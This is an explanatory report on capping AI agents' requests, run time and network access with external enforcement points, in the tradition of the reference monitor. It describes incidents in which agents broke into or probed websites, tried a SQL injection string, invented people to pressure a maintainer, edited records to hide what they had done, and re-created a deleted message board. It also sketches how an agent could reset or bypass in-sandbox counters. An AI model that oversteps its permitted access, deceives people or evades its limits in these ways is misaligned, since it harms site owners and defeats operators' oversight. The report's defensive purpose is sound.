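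In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

No one should apply the rate of ten runs in 122 to ordinary agents. The task was to hack something, and Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." AISI had also deliberately switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one line of activity by one agent, and AISI can't yet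 tell to what extent the agents thought the situation was fictional.

AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, so they were not ignoring a stated limit either. The institute had not previously realised that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as people intend, needed such an instruction. The incident is therefore evidence about trained judgement on its own, under conditions chosen to strain it. The misconfigured prompts do not fully explain the result, since in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

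AISI concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries" and is adding network controls. It had given agents internet access so that they could download tools. Downloading tools doesn't require permission to open accounts or post messages, so a narrower permission could have served the same purpose.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has dealt with the same problem in ordinary programs for half a century. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, set out the idea of a *reference monitor*, a component that stands between programs and the resources they try to access and decides whether to allow each request. Every access must go through the monitor, the programs it controls must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for someone to verify that it works.

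Two design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, complement these conditions. *Complete mediation* means checking every access. *Fail-safe defaults* means denying access without explicit permission, which *Protection of Information*, a summary of the principles, condenses to "default should be lack of access".

None of this requires an opinion about the program's intentions, which suits AI agents because people disagree about what intentions they have, if any. An enforcement point is a reference monitor for an agent's requests, and each condition rules out some limits that look sound.

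Complete mediation means that every access must go through the monitor. An agent's requests can leave through the browser, the code runner, a helper agent or an installer that fetches software. Scientific American reports that the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in used the company's internal package manager, a service for distributing software components, as a message board. After OpenAI deleted the board and rebuilt the system, the agents re-created the board by another method. A counter on the browser would have recorded none of those messages. Complete mediation also requires checks after the first one, so if a permitted page redirects the agent to another host, the monitor must check that host too.

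The condition about tampering rules out a very common design. Suppose a developer writes a script that fetches web pages, counts the requests in a file and blocks any after the twentieth. The developer puts both in the agent's working folder, where the agent can also run code. At the twenty-first request, the script returns "limit reached". The agent can then reset the count to zero, delete the check from the script, or write five lines of its own code to fetch the page without changing the count.

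An agent could do any of this without scheming. Agents spend much of their time repairing scripts that return errors, so when this script returns one, the agent may try to repair it too.

The developer can fix this by moving the same counter to a separate machine that the agent cannot log in to but must go through to reach the network. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did something similar with their timer, which ran outside the container (the sealed environment where the agent worked). The agent could check the time but could not see or change the recorded runtime. They also cite an investigation in which agents, believed to be OpenAI's, used an external "heartbeat" to probe when their runs would end. An operator should therefore assume that some agents will examine the limits on them.

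Anderson's requirement that the monitor be small favours crude rules. A request counter adds one for each request and refuses any that exceed the cap, and a programmer can read all of its code in a minute. A second language model that judges whether each request is reasonable is useful in addition to a fixed limit, but a poor substitute for one. It could catch requests that a counter allows, but nobody can verify it in Anderson's sense, and a persuasive web page might influence it as easily as it influences the agent.

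Fail-safe defaults deny access in cases that nobody planned for. If the agent tries to reach an unlisted host, the enforcement point blocks it. If the counter crashes and loses its total, the agent gets no requests rather than an unlimited number. A newly added tool has no network access until somebody grants it. These defaults will annoy people, but someone will report a wrongly refused request the same day, whereas the breach at Services Australia went unnoticed for eight weeks.

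### An alert is not a limit

Many settings called a "limit" or "budget" do not block any requests. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes two controls on what customers pay to use its models from their own programs. When spending reaches the amount set for an alert, OpenAI sends a notification and continues to process requests. When spending reaches a hard limit, further requests to the model return an error. To enforce a hard limit, a customer who has entered a monthly amount must also turn on a separate setting.

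If a limit only triggers an alert, the agent keeps running until a person responds. Suppose the alert goes out at the five-hundredth request, the agent sends one request a second, and the person on duty needs twenty minutes to read the message and stop the run. The agent sends another 1,200 requests in that time.

AISI's staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of a security alert about unusual traffic and had ended all the runs within an hour. But the unsanctioned actions had started on 25 July, three days before the alert. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring. He has a point, since monitoring can reveal things that no limit anticipated, but it cannot take back what the agent has already sent.

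A hard limit can lag as well. OpenAI warns that spending may slightly exceed the configured amount while the change takes effect. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, includes a test of a gateway that counts a call's cost only after the call returns. The gateway overshot by the cost of whichever call crossed the threshold. Requests are easier to limit than money. Each request adds exactly one to the total, so a request cap can be checked before the request is sent and need not overshoot.

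Spending limits are also an imperfect fit because they restrict calls to the model, not the agent's requests to other people's websites, and a run can do a lot of damage for a few cents. They do stop the loop, because an agent can't choose another action when its program can't call the model. OpenAI's limits apply to a whole project or organisation for a month, which is far too coarse for one run. Anthropic offers a finer control, which sets a maximum cost for a single session and pauses the session when it reaches that cost. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) introduces this control with the remark that an unattended agent "has no natural stopping point on cost".

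An operator should test that a limit actually blocks further requests, even if the documentation says it does. In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a customer reported that project limits had become notifications only, while the documentation still described them as hard limits. The customer said that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed this. Nobody else has verified the report, and OpenAI's current documentation describes both hard limits and notification-only ones, but any customer can check by setting a very low limit and exceeding it.

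### What fixed limits get wrong

A fixed limit takes no account of context. Suppose the limit is twenty requests, and the agent finds the ministry's list of annual reports with its twentieth. It needs one more request to open the right report, and a sensible person would allow it, but the limit blocks it. The operator can reduce this problem by setting different limits for different tasks and by letting the agent refer the decision to a person who can raise the limit. But the agent's own prediction that one more request will be enough should not change the limit, because Lin's models produced similar predictions on runs that failed.

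Limits also stop legitimate work. In *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026), caps below 20 tool calls often cut searches short and lowered accuracy, while caps above 30 brought no measurable gain. The harm therefore depends heavily on where the cap is set, and an operator can measure it.

The best argument for relying on judgement is that no set of rules foresees every case. If the housing agent is limited to twenty requests, ten minutes and the statistics office's site, it can still use its first request to try the address of next month's unreleased figures, because that address is on the permitted site. A tighter list of permitted paths would stop this request, but nobody can list every improper thing an agent might do on a site it is allowed to use. Only good judgement can cover the remaining cases, and it has to come from training.

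Training does help. Lin and colleagues trained a small model to recognise when a puzzle was no longer solvable within the budget, and its accuracy rose from 25.5 to about 90 per cent. In AgentTime, the difference between Fable and Astra mostly remained when the researchers swapped the programs that the models ran in, so it came largely from the models themselves, which a developer can presumably improve. But such gains may not carry over to new situations. When Lin and colleagues tested trained models on a different kind of task, the models kept only 17 to 36 per cent of their original score.

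Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, is more pessimistic. He told Scientific American that AI companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to stop models from taking unauthorised routes and still can't do it.

Operators can combine training with an external limit. Training affects how often an agent reaches the limit and how well it behaves before then. The external limit caps how far the agent can go when its judgement fails, and it still applies if the operator switches to another model. It also makes sense to tell the agent what the limit is. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that agents aware of their budget make better use of additional tool calls. An agent that knows it has twenty requests may stop after eighteen, before any request is blocked.

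## Capping the number of requests

The request cap is the simplest of the three limits. Deciding what to count is difficult, because a cap that looks strict for one run can still allow a very large total across many runs.

### A question about school counsellors

On 17 June 2026, the day before the Medicare breach, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website that publishes civil rights data about schools. Cable, Chiu and colleagues found the requests in the records of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that the agents had used as a relay (*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, 2026).

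The agents were apparently trying to answer a single question from DeepSearchQA, Google's public set of test questions for agents that search the web. The question asks which of South Carolina, North Carolina, Georgia and Virginia had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of race-related harassment or bullying in the 2017–2018 school year.

The data is on a public site whose address takes three numeric codes, for the survey year, the measure and the state. The code for the school year in question is 9, the code for race-based bullying is 130, and the codes for the four states are 11, 28, 41 and 46. An agent that already knew the codes would need about eight requests, two measures for each of four states. But the agents often had to work out the year's code, and often did so by trying numbers in order.

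An agent that guesses codes by counting up can quickly send a large number of requests. If it counts up from 1 for each code separately, it reaches year 9, measure 130 and state 46 after 9 + 130 + 46 = 185 requests. If it tries every combination, it sends 9 × 130 × 46 = 53,820. About a thousand agents using the first method, or four using the second, could account for the day's traffic. Nobody outside the operator knows how many agents took part, and a cap on each run would have had very different effects in the two cases.

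There is good evidence linking some of the traffic to this question. More than 10,000 requests, only about a twentieth of the total, carried an extra tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6 per cent of those used a combination of the year, measure and state codes that the question calls for. The tag also suggests a link to OpenAI, although anyone could have added it. OpenAI had not confirmed the attempted break-in when Condon (2026) reported on it for the Associated Press in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

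The attempt took less than a minute. Just after 11.25 UTC, by the archive's timestamps, requests began to arrive with odd values for the state: 0, −1, 99, 999, two states at once, and no state at all. Cable and colleagues can't tell what these were for without the agents' reasoning. They might have been attempts to get all the states in one request, or tests of how the site handled bad input. About 40 seconds after the first of them, a request arrived with "1 OR 1=1" as the state.

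This is a *SQL injection*, an old way of attacking websites that build database queries from whatever a visitor sends. An unprotected site would pass the text straight to its database, which would look for records where the state is 1 or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the database would return every record. The attempt failed, and the department found no evidence of impact on its website or databases, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026).

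### What to count

An operator can count requests at five levels, and each has a gap that another level covers.

| Cap on | Works against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at one identical request | A program repeating a failed call | Any change to the request |
| Requests per tool | Heavy use of the browser | The same request sent from the code runner |
| Requests per host | One run pressing one site | The same run moving on to other sites |
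| Requests per run | One agent that does not give up | Many runs doing the same thing |
| Requests per fleet | A very large total | The whole total landing on one site |

Ordinary software counts attempts at one identical request, which is the weakest of the five counts for an agent. The odd values at the Education Department's site were all different, so a counter of identical requests would have recorded each one as a first attempt.

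The "oai" tags would have defeated such a counter even when the agents asked for the same data twice. In one example that Cable and colleagues give, the tag continues with a 17-digit number. If its first ten digits are a Unix time, which counts the seconds since the start of 1970, they give a moment 17 seconds before the archive recorded the request. So the agent, or a script it had written, was probably stamping each request with the current time, likely to make the archive treat every address as new and fetch the page again instead of returning a stored copy. No two addresses stamped in this way would match.

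An operator could set the counter to ignore unknown tags, but the counter would then need rules for which parts of an address matter on every site. Counting all requests to the host is much easier.

An agent, its helpers and any repeat attempts at the same task have to share one cap on requests. If the operator allows 100 requests per agent and the agent can start ten helpers, each with its own allowance of 100, the run can send 1,100 requests. If a second attempt gets a new allowance, an agent that fails at request 100 can start again from zero.

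A cap per host can allow more requests than intended, because an organisation may spread its site over several addresses that all lead to the same few machines. If it uses one address for pages, one for data and one for maps, a cap of 500 per address allows 1,500 requests to those machines. An operator who knows that one organisation runs all three addresses can apply a single cap to them.

### Why a rate limit is not a total

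Many systems already limit requests per second, but this does not cap the total number of requests. One request per second is a light load for most websites, yet it adds up to 86,400 requests a day.

The traffic of 17 June was not especially fast: 200,000 requests over a whole day average 2.3 a second, though the real traffic was probably less even and some of it faster. In an apparently similar but slower case, agents allegedly belonging to OpenAI scanned a United Nations data site over 16,000 times in about three months (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*). That is roughly 200 scans a day, or one every seven minutes, which no sensible rate limit would have stopped.

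A rate limit keeps an agent from overloading a server, while a cap on total requests limits how many things the agent can try. Under a strict rate limit, the forty seconds of odd inputs would have taken a few minutes, with the same result.

Yorishiro-proxy, a security testing program that carries an AI agent's requests to the network, has separate settings for requests per second, total requests and session length. Its documentation, *Rate limits and diagnostic budgets*, gives a cautious sample configuration of 5 requests a second, 500 in total and 15 minutes. At full speed, the agent would reach the total limit in 100 seconds. Without that limit, it could send 4,500 requests in the 15 minutes. Another sample, which sets the outer bounds for a session, allows 50 requests a second, 10,000 in total and up to four hours. Without the total limit, the agent could send 720,000 requests in that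 time, 72 times the limit.

A rate limit is still worth having because it protects the site from sudden bursts of requests and gives a person more time to respond to an alert before the agent has used up its total.

### How one request becomes 64

Suppose the agent looking for the housing figure uses its fetching tool to request one page from a failing server. The tool's network library makes up to four attempts before it reports an error. The developer doesn't know this and has wrapped the tool in a function that also makes four attempts. The company sends all its traffic through a gateway, a machine at the edge of its network, which another department has also set to try four times.

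The gateway tries the server four times and reports a failure. The library counts that as one failed attempt and tries again, so the gateway makes four more. After four rounds of this the library gives up, having caused 16 requests, and the developer's function starts the library over again. The server receives

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

requests, and the conversation contains one failed call. If the model then calls the tool three more times, the total is 256. Nobody chose that number. Each of the three people who set a limit chose a reasonable one, and together they produced a flood aimed at a server that was already in trouble.

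Retries multiply across layers only when every layer retries after the same failure. Layers usually retry after a timeout, and a layer that retries after any error will also retry after a refusal.

The simplest fix is to let one layer retry and limit the others to a single attempt, which reduces the 64 requests to 4. This requires knowing which layers retry, and retries in a library or a gateway don't appear in the conversation. An operator can find them by pointing the agent's tool at a test server that always fails, asking for one page, and counting the requests that arrive.

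The position of the counter matters for the same reason. In this example, a counter on the agent's tool calls records 1, a counter between the library and the gateway records 16, and only a counter on the far side of the gateway records all 64. A request cap should therefore count requests at the last point the operator controls before the traffic reaches the internet. If that point is the gateway, it has to count every attempt it makes, not just the requests it receives.

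### Retry budgets

Engineers who run large online services faced this problem long before agents did, and they usually handle it with a *retry budget*, which limits a client's total retries instead of the attempts at each request. Amazon's libraries use such a budget, which runs out after 35 retries if nothing succeeds. Another design ties retries to ordinary traffic, for example by allowing one retry for every ten original requests. When everything fails, a layer with that rule sends 1.1 times its normal traffic instead of four times. Three such layers together produce 1.1³, or about 1.33, times the normal traffic instead of 64 times.

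Retry budgets work well for the tools underneath an agent, because those tools resend the same request when it fails. They do little to limit the agent itself. When an agent rewords a failed request or tries the next number in a sequence, the software below it cannot connect the new request with the failed one and counts it as original. Under a rule that allows one retry for every ten original requests, the new request also adds a tenth of a retry to the client's budget.

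A budget also limits only one client. If 1,200 runs each had their own client with a quota like Amazon's, they could send a total of 42,000 retries before using up their quotas.

### From one run to a fleet

The figure of 1,200 runs is realistic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents were running in the OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

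A cap of 100 requests per run is fairly strict for a research task, but 1,200 runs can still send 120,000 requests without any of them exceeding the cap. If the runs all have the same question, as they often do in training and evaluation, most of those requests may go to the same site.

Lowering the cap on each run does not solve this, so the runs need to share one count. Suppose the operator decides that the statistics office should receive at most 1,000 requests a day from the whole fleet. With 1,200 runs a day, a cap of 20 requests per run allows 24,000. Even a cap of one request per run, which is too low for any run to do anything useful, allows 1,200.

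With a shared cap of *H* requests to a host, a separate cap of *c* per run and *N* runs, the most that the host can receive is

min(*H*, *N* × *c*)

The shared cap protects the host when *N* is large. Each run still needs its own cap, because otherwise a single run that keeps retrying could use up all 1,000 requests and leave none for the other 1,199.

A count shared between runs is harder to build than a private one. Suppose the cap is 1,000, 999 requests have gone out, and two runs ask for permission at once. If the enforcement point reads the count for both before adding to it, both get through and the total is 1,001. With 1,200 runs asking at once, the total could in principle exceed the cap by 1,199. To prevent this, the enforcement point has to check the count and add to it in one indivisible step, which any ordinary database can do.

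Operators often have several gateways, perhaps one for each region. If four gateways each separately allow 1,000 requests, the host can receive 4,000. To keep the total at 1,000, the gateways can all check one central count, or each can get a quarter of the allowance. Splitting the allowance is simpler and doesn't depend on a central machine that could fail, but one gateway may then refuse requests while another has plenty left.

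If a daily cap resets at midnight, an agent fleet can send twice the cap within a couple of minutes. With a cap of 1,000 requests, for example, it can send 1,000 at 23.59 and another 1,000 at 00.00. Counting requests over a rolling 24-hour period, instead of resetting the count once a day, avoids this.

The gateway can also reduce demand by sharing results. If 1,200 runs need the same housing table, it can fetch the table once and give each run a copy. A cap of 1,000 requests then covers 1,000 different pages, which is generous for most questions.

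A cap shared across a fleet has two gaps that better counting cannot close. First, agents can reach a site through relay services, so the destination scope has to account for them. On 17 June, a counter at the operator's gateway would have recorded requests to Arquivo.pt, and the Education Department's count would have stayed at zero unless the counter also read the address that the archive was to fetch for each request. Second, the cap covers only one operator's fleet. DeepSearchQA is public, so any developer can test its agents on the question about school counsellors. If ten developers do so and each allows 1,000 requests to the site, the site can receive 10,000, and none of the developers can tell what the total is.

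### How current tools count

Settings with similar names count different things, so an operator has to check the documentation to learn what increases each count, what resets it, and what happens when it reaches the limit.

Pydantic's framework, Pydantic AI, resets a tool's retry count each time that tool succeeds. According to Pydantic, a retry follows when the model calls a tool with invalid arguments, when the tool takes too long, when the model names a tool that doesn't exist, or when the tool's own code triggers a retry. If a fetching tool receives "access denied" from a website and returns those words as an ordinary result, the call counts as a success and the retry count goes back to zero. An agent with a retry limit of one could therefore collect fifty refusals in a row.

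A limit of *N* retries allows *N* + 1 attempts, so the default limit of one allows two attempts, and an operator who wants only one must set the limit to zero. When a tool uses up its attempts, the framework raises an error in the surrounding program instead of sending the model another message.

If the model calls a tool that does not exist, the framework returns a list of the real tools and starts a budget under the invented name. A model that calls "get_page", then "open_page", then "read_page" therefore gets a new budget each time. These calls don't harm any website because they send no requests, but they prolong the run, and each turn requires another paid call to the model.

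Developers can also have a tool report a failure without using any of the retry budget. Pydantic points them to a separate setting, UsageLimits, to limit such failures. If a developer uses Pydantic's testing software to repeat a whole task after a failure, the repeated task starts with all its budgets full. The retry count does its intended job well, which is to help a model correct a malformed call without looping, but it doesn't cap requests.

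Cloudflare's documentation is ambiguous about its default number of attempts. It describes a function that "retries up to three times", which would mean four attempts by Pydantic's way of counting. But the setting is named "maxAttempts", its minimum is 1, and the function numbers its attempts from 1, so the default is most likely three attempts, including the first. The difference grows when three layers of retries multiply: three attempts per layer allow up to 27 requests, while four allow up to 64.

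Cloudflare's framework also runs tasks on a schedule, and each scheduled run gets its own attempts. One example in the documentation polls a data source every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, with a maximum of five attempts per poll. If each attempt sends one request and every attempt fails, the source receives 14,400 requests a day. This continues for as long as the schedule exists, because the framework schedules the next poll whether or not the last one worked.

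Yorishiro-proxy comes closer to a true request cap. It counts every request that passes through it, successful or not, and stops accepting new ones when the count reaches a limit. The operator sets an upper bound in a file that the proxy reads when it starts, and nobody can change that bound while the proxy is running. The agent can also set its own limit, and the proxy applies the lower of the two. If the operator sets 5,000 and the agent sets 1,000, the limit is 1,000. If the agent later asks for 50,000, it still gets no more than 5,000.

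This division of labour is sensible because the agent may know that a task is small and can hold itself to a lower limit, but it can never raise the limit. The cap only works if the agent cannot bypass the proxy. The documentation also describes two details that could surprise an operator. Setting a rate limit to zero removes it, so an operator who enters 0 to block all requests will instead leave them unlimited. The limits for individual hosts cover only the rate, so an operator who wants no more than 1,000 requests in total to the statistics office has to build that count separately.

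Toolkits for building agents usually offer a limit on turns as well. Anthropic's does, and it counts each round of tool calls as one turn. But a model can call several tools in one turn, and a single call to the code runner can contain a script that requests every combination of year, measure and state. A script of about ten lines could send all 53,820 requests in one turn.

A turn limit is useful for another reason. It bounds how often the model gets to choose a new approach after a failure, and those choices are where escalation happens. An operator who sets a limit of 15 turns and a cap of 100 requests has limited the number of ideas that the agent can try as well as the traffic it can cause. (Within one script an agent can still try several ideas, so the bound on ideas is a loose one.)

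### Thirteen requests out of 899

A cap on requests limits how much an agent does, but not what it uses each request for. A case from Canada shows that an attempted break-in can take little traffic.

On 28 May and 9 June 2026, the search page of Library and Archives Canada, the federal agency that keeps the country's historical records, received 899 requests about divorces between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen of them carried attack payloads (text designed to exploit a security hole) instead of ordinary search terms. Cable and colleagues, who found these requests in the same Portuguese archive, describe the attempts as rudimentary and apparently unsuccessful. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said there was no indication of a breach, according to The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026).

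It is unclear whose agents made the requests. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, although the tactics resemble activity from about the same time that they do attribute to it. Digital Trends' *Once again, AI agents tried to break into a government website*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI has acknowledged only that its models tried to reach public information on Canadian government sites.

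899 requests over two days is far fewer than 200,000 in a day. A cap of 100 per run might not have stopped any of them, since nine runs could have sent them all without exceeding it. A much lower cap would have helped, but only to a limited extent. If the 13 payloads were scattered at random among the requests, each request had a 1.4 per cent chance of being one. A run with 20 requests would then have a 25 per cent chance of including at least one payload, and a run with 100 requests would have a 77 per cent chance.

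Agents tend to try ordinary methods first, so improper requests probably come later in a run. A low cap should therefore block a larger share of the improper requests than of the proper ones, and these percentages may be too pessimistic. But agents can escalate quickly. At the Education Department's site, the odd state numbers and the injection took about ten requests in total. A cap of 20 would have allowed about ten ordinary requests and then the whole sequence.

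A tight cap could give an agent more reason to use an intrusive method. An agent collecting figures for fifty states with twenty requests left could not request them one at a time, but a successful injection would return them all at once. This is a guess, and the logs contain no evidence that any of these agents was trying to save requests.

A cap on the number of requests counts every request equally, even though requests differ greatly in size and effect. One may fetch a single number, while another may download an entire database, overwrite a file or submit a form in somebody's name.

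## Capping the total duration

Agent software has many time settings, but few of them limit the length of a whole run, so an agent with a 30-second timeout can still run for hours.

### Timeouts, idle time and deadlines

A *request timeout* limits how long a program waits for one reply. When it expires, the program often starts new work. Cloudflare's *Request timeouts and retries with AI Gateway*, which covers a gateway for calls to language models, describes the timeout as a way to "trigger fallbacks or a retry". A tool that fetches web pages can work the same way.

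An *idle timeout* ends a session after a period without activity. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* describes a service that runs each agent session in its own small virtual machine and, by default, shuts the machine down after 15 idle minutes. Every new call to the session restarts that timer. This is useful when a user has left, but it doesn't stop an agent that keeps trying, because that agent isn't idle. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar timer for helper agents. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, it stops a helper after ten minutes without progress, and each new piece of the model's output restarts the timer. A helper that keeps guessing addresses therefore counts as making progress, even after hundreds of guesses.

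Vendors do not use these words consistently. Novita AI's *Timeout Handle* uses "timeout" to mean the maximum lifetime of a sandbox (an isolated machine that runs an agent's code), counted from its creation regardless of activity. This is much closer to a deadline than to a request timeout.

### How 30 seconds becomes 14 minutes

Suppose the agent looking for the housing figure has a fetching tool that makes up to six attempts at a page. It gives each attempt 30 seconds, and it waits 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds between them. If the server never answers, the call takes

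6 × 30 + (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) = 211 seconds

Doubling the wait after each failure, called *exponential backoff*, gives an overloaded server longer to recover each time. If the tool also adds *jitter* by picking each wait at random between zero and the full value, as Amazon's libraries do, the waits add up to 15.5 seconds on average instead of 31, and the 211 seconds are the worst case.

Backoff spaces out the attempts but doesn't set when the agent gives up, and it adds little to the total here. The framework in Cloudflare's *Retries* caps each wait at three seconds by default, which would make the waits 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3 seconds, or 12 seconds of a 192-second total.

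The agent then tries the housing ministry, an international database and a web archive, and none of them responds either. Four sources at 211 seconds each take 844 seconds, or about 14 minutes. If the model calls the tool three times for each source, the total is 42 minutes, and nothing in the settings stops the agent from trying a fifth source.

Even the 211-second figure holds only if the timeout covers a whole attempt. Some timeouts measure only the time since data last arrived. One in Claude Code, for example, ends a model response after five minutes without data. A server that sent one character a minute would never trigger it.

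A ten-minute deadline prevents any request to the fourth source. The first two sources use 422 seconds, which leaves 178 seconds for the third. Five attempts at the third source and the four waits between them take 165 seconds. The next wait is 16 seconds and would end three seconds after the deadline, so a tool that checks the deadline can skip the wait and report the failure immediately.

### A clock the agent cannot reset

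The clock has to run outside the agent, for the same reasons as a request counter. GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration* describes a good example, a limit on the wall-clock time of an entire agent job. Wall-clock time includes time spent waiting. The caps in Anthropic's guide to its agent loop are on turns and spending, and neither total increases while a tool waits for a slow server. The session limit in GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) covers helper agents and background work, but it too is a limit on spending.

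It also matters who can reset the timer. E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes, lets a program set a new timeout on a running sandbox, counted from that moment. An agent with the key to the operator's E2B account could therefore keep extending its own run. On AWS, the lifetime timer starts when the machine does and no one can reset it, but the session can continue on a new machine, so the timer limits each machine rather than the whole run. To limit the whole run, an operator has to store its end time separately and refuse to give the run a new machine after that time.

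Yorishiro-proxy's limit on session length works like its request cap, in that the agent can shorten it but not lengthen it. Once the time is up, the proxy refuses new requests but doesn't end the run, so something else has to do that.

### Passing the remaining time down

Each helper needs to inherit the run's deadline. Suppose a run has 10 minutes, but every helper gets 10 minutes of its own. A helper started at minute 9 can work until minute 19. If it starts another helper at minute 18, the second helper can work until minute 28.

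The operator can prevent this by passing down the end time itself, such as 14.10, instead of a duration. A duration goes out of date while a message waits in a queue. Each helper or tool then works for its own limit or the time remaining, whichever is shorter, and with three seconds left a 30-second request gets three seconds. (The machines' clocks have to agree, but a second or two rarely matters.)

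Anthropic's toolkit already has a similar cap on spending. Helpers' spending counts towards the run's total, and once the total reaches the cap, the agent can't start another helper and the program stops any still running in the background. A deadline should work the same way.

Tools may have their own time limits. AWS's agents can use a hosted browser whose sessions end after 15 minutes by default, according to AWS's *Session management*. If the operator limits the agent to five minutes and changes nothing else, the browser session may stay open for another ten.

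### Background jobs and credentials

When a command in Claude Code reaches its time limit, the program usually moves it to the background and lets it continue, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. A script working through 53,820 combinations of codes would keep running while Claude did something else. Operators can turn off the move to the background. Commands that the main agent started also keep running after its final answer, except in unattended mode, where they end shortly afterwards.

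A cap on a run's total duration should also cover scheduled jobs, because Claude Code restores a session's unexpired scheduled prompts when somebody resumes the session. On E2B, processes in a sandbox keep running after the connection is lost, so closing the operator's window may not stop them. The safest way to end a run is to shut down the whole machine and cancel the run's schedules.

Credentials that expire at the deadline also stop any agent activity the operator has overlooked. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot agent sessions* (2026) describes an accidental example. For 53 minutes on 27 February, an expired credential inside GitHub's own service caused about 87 per cent of attempts to start or use agent sessions to fail, without anyone having to find the sessions one by one.

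Credential expiry does not stop requests that need no credential, and the flaw in the Medicare portal could be used without one. The operator can close that gap by making the enforcement point require a pass from each run, even for public pages, and having the pass expire at the deadline. The component that issues passes must not renew them. This works only if every request goes through the enforcement point.

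### Half-finished writes

If an agent only reads, an operator can stop it at any time and lose only its notes. An agent is harder to stop safely if it also performs *writes*, which are actions that change something, such as saving a file or submitting a form. If the deadline arrives after the agent submits a booking but before it receives a reply, the booking may or may not exist, and submitting it again could create a second one.

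The simplest precaution is to stop new writes before the deadline, for example after nine minutes of a ten-minute run, so that those in progress can finish. The program should also record each write before sending it and keep the record outside the agent's machine, so that somebody can check what happened before anyone tries again. Some services accept a unique label with each request and ignore any repeat with the same label.

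For the operator's own files, the agent can work on a copy and replace the original only when the work is complete. Databases can group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do.

Pausing the machine instead of shutting it down does not end the run. When time runs out, E2B by default destroys the sandbox and everything in it. If the operator chooses to pause instead, E2B keeps the files and memory indefinitely, including any running programs. That helps someone who wants to inspect an interrupted write. But a resumed program continues where it stopped, and with one optional setting, the next web request to the sandbox resumes it. Resuming also restarts E2B's limit on continuous running time.

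Ending a run does not undo what the agent has done. At Services Australia, a deadline would have left in place the files the agent had already written.

### What current products set by default

The defaults range from two minutes to eight hours, partly because they apply to different things.

| Product | Default | Longest setting | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Workflows (GitHub) | 20 minutes | 6 hours | Agent job ends |
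| AgentCore Runtime (AWS) | 8 hours, or 15 minutes idle | 8 hours, or 14 days on the Instances option | Machine stops, session can continue on another |
| AgentCore Browser (AWS) | 15 minutes | 8 hours | Browser session ends |
| Sandbox (E2B) | 5 minutes | 1 or 24 hours, depending on the plan | Sandbox is gone, or pauses |
| Sandbox (Novita AI) | 5 minutes | Not stated | Sandbox stops |
| One command in Claude Code (Anthropic) | 2 minutes | 10 minutes, unless the operator raises it | Command usually moves to the background |

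GitHub's limit is the only one in the table that covers a whole agent job. The table omits Anthropic's toolkit because its loop runs until Claude finishes, unless the operator adds a limit.

Cloud companies are raising these maximums. Vercel has extended the longest run of its sandboxes from 5 hours to 24. AWS added the 14-day option in August 2026 for agents that need to work continuously for several days, according to *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents* (Tarre, 2026). At one request a second, an agent can send 28,800 requests in eight hours and about 1.2 million in 14 days.

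AWS says its limits are meant to clean up idle sessions and stop machines from using resources indefinitely. That makes sense for a company renting out machines, but a default chosen for that purpose is a poor guide to how long an agent should spend looking for one statistic. An operator whose research tasks normally take four minutes has no reason to accept an eight-hour limit.

### Harm within seconds

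A deadline limits how long an agent can affect other people's systems, but it doesn't restrict what the agent does in that time. At the US Education Department's site, about 40 seconds passed between the first odd input and the attempted break-in, which is one-fifteenth of a ten-minute deadline. A deadline long enough for useful research wouldn't reliably prevent a similar attempt.

A deadline should still prevent some break-ins, because agents tend to try ordinary methods first. If those methods take eight minutes to fail, a ten-minute deadline leaves the agent two minutes to attempt a break-in, while an eight-hour deadline leaves nearly eight hours. The benefit is smaller for a fast agent, which may exhaust the ordinary methods in one minute.

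A deadline on each run also does not limit the fleet as a whole. If 1,200 runs have ten minutes each, they have 200 hours of working time in total, and they can spend all of it on the same site at once. An operator who starts a new run whenever one expires can keep the fleet working for months. The task therefore needs an end date as well as a deadline for each run.

### Does time pressure cause shortcuts?

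One objection to deadlines is that they could encourage the behaviour they are meant to limit, because an agent short of time may be more willing to cheat. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) lists upcoming deadlines, small budgets and unreliable tools among the pressures that can lead an agent to put its task ahead of safety rules.

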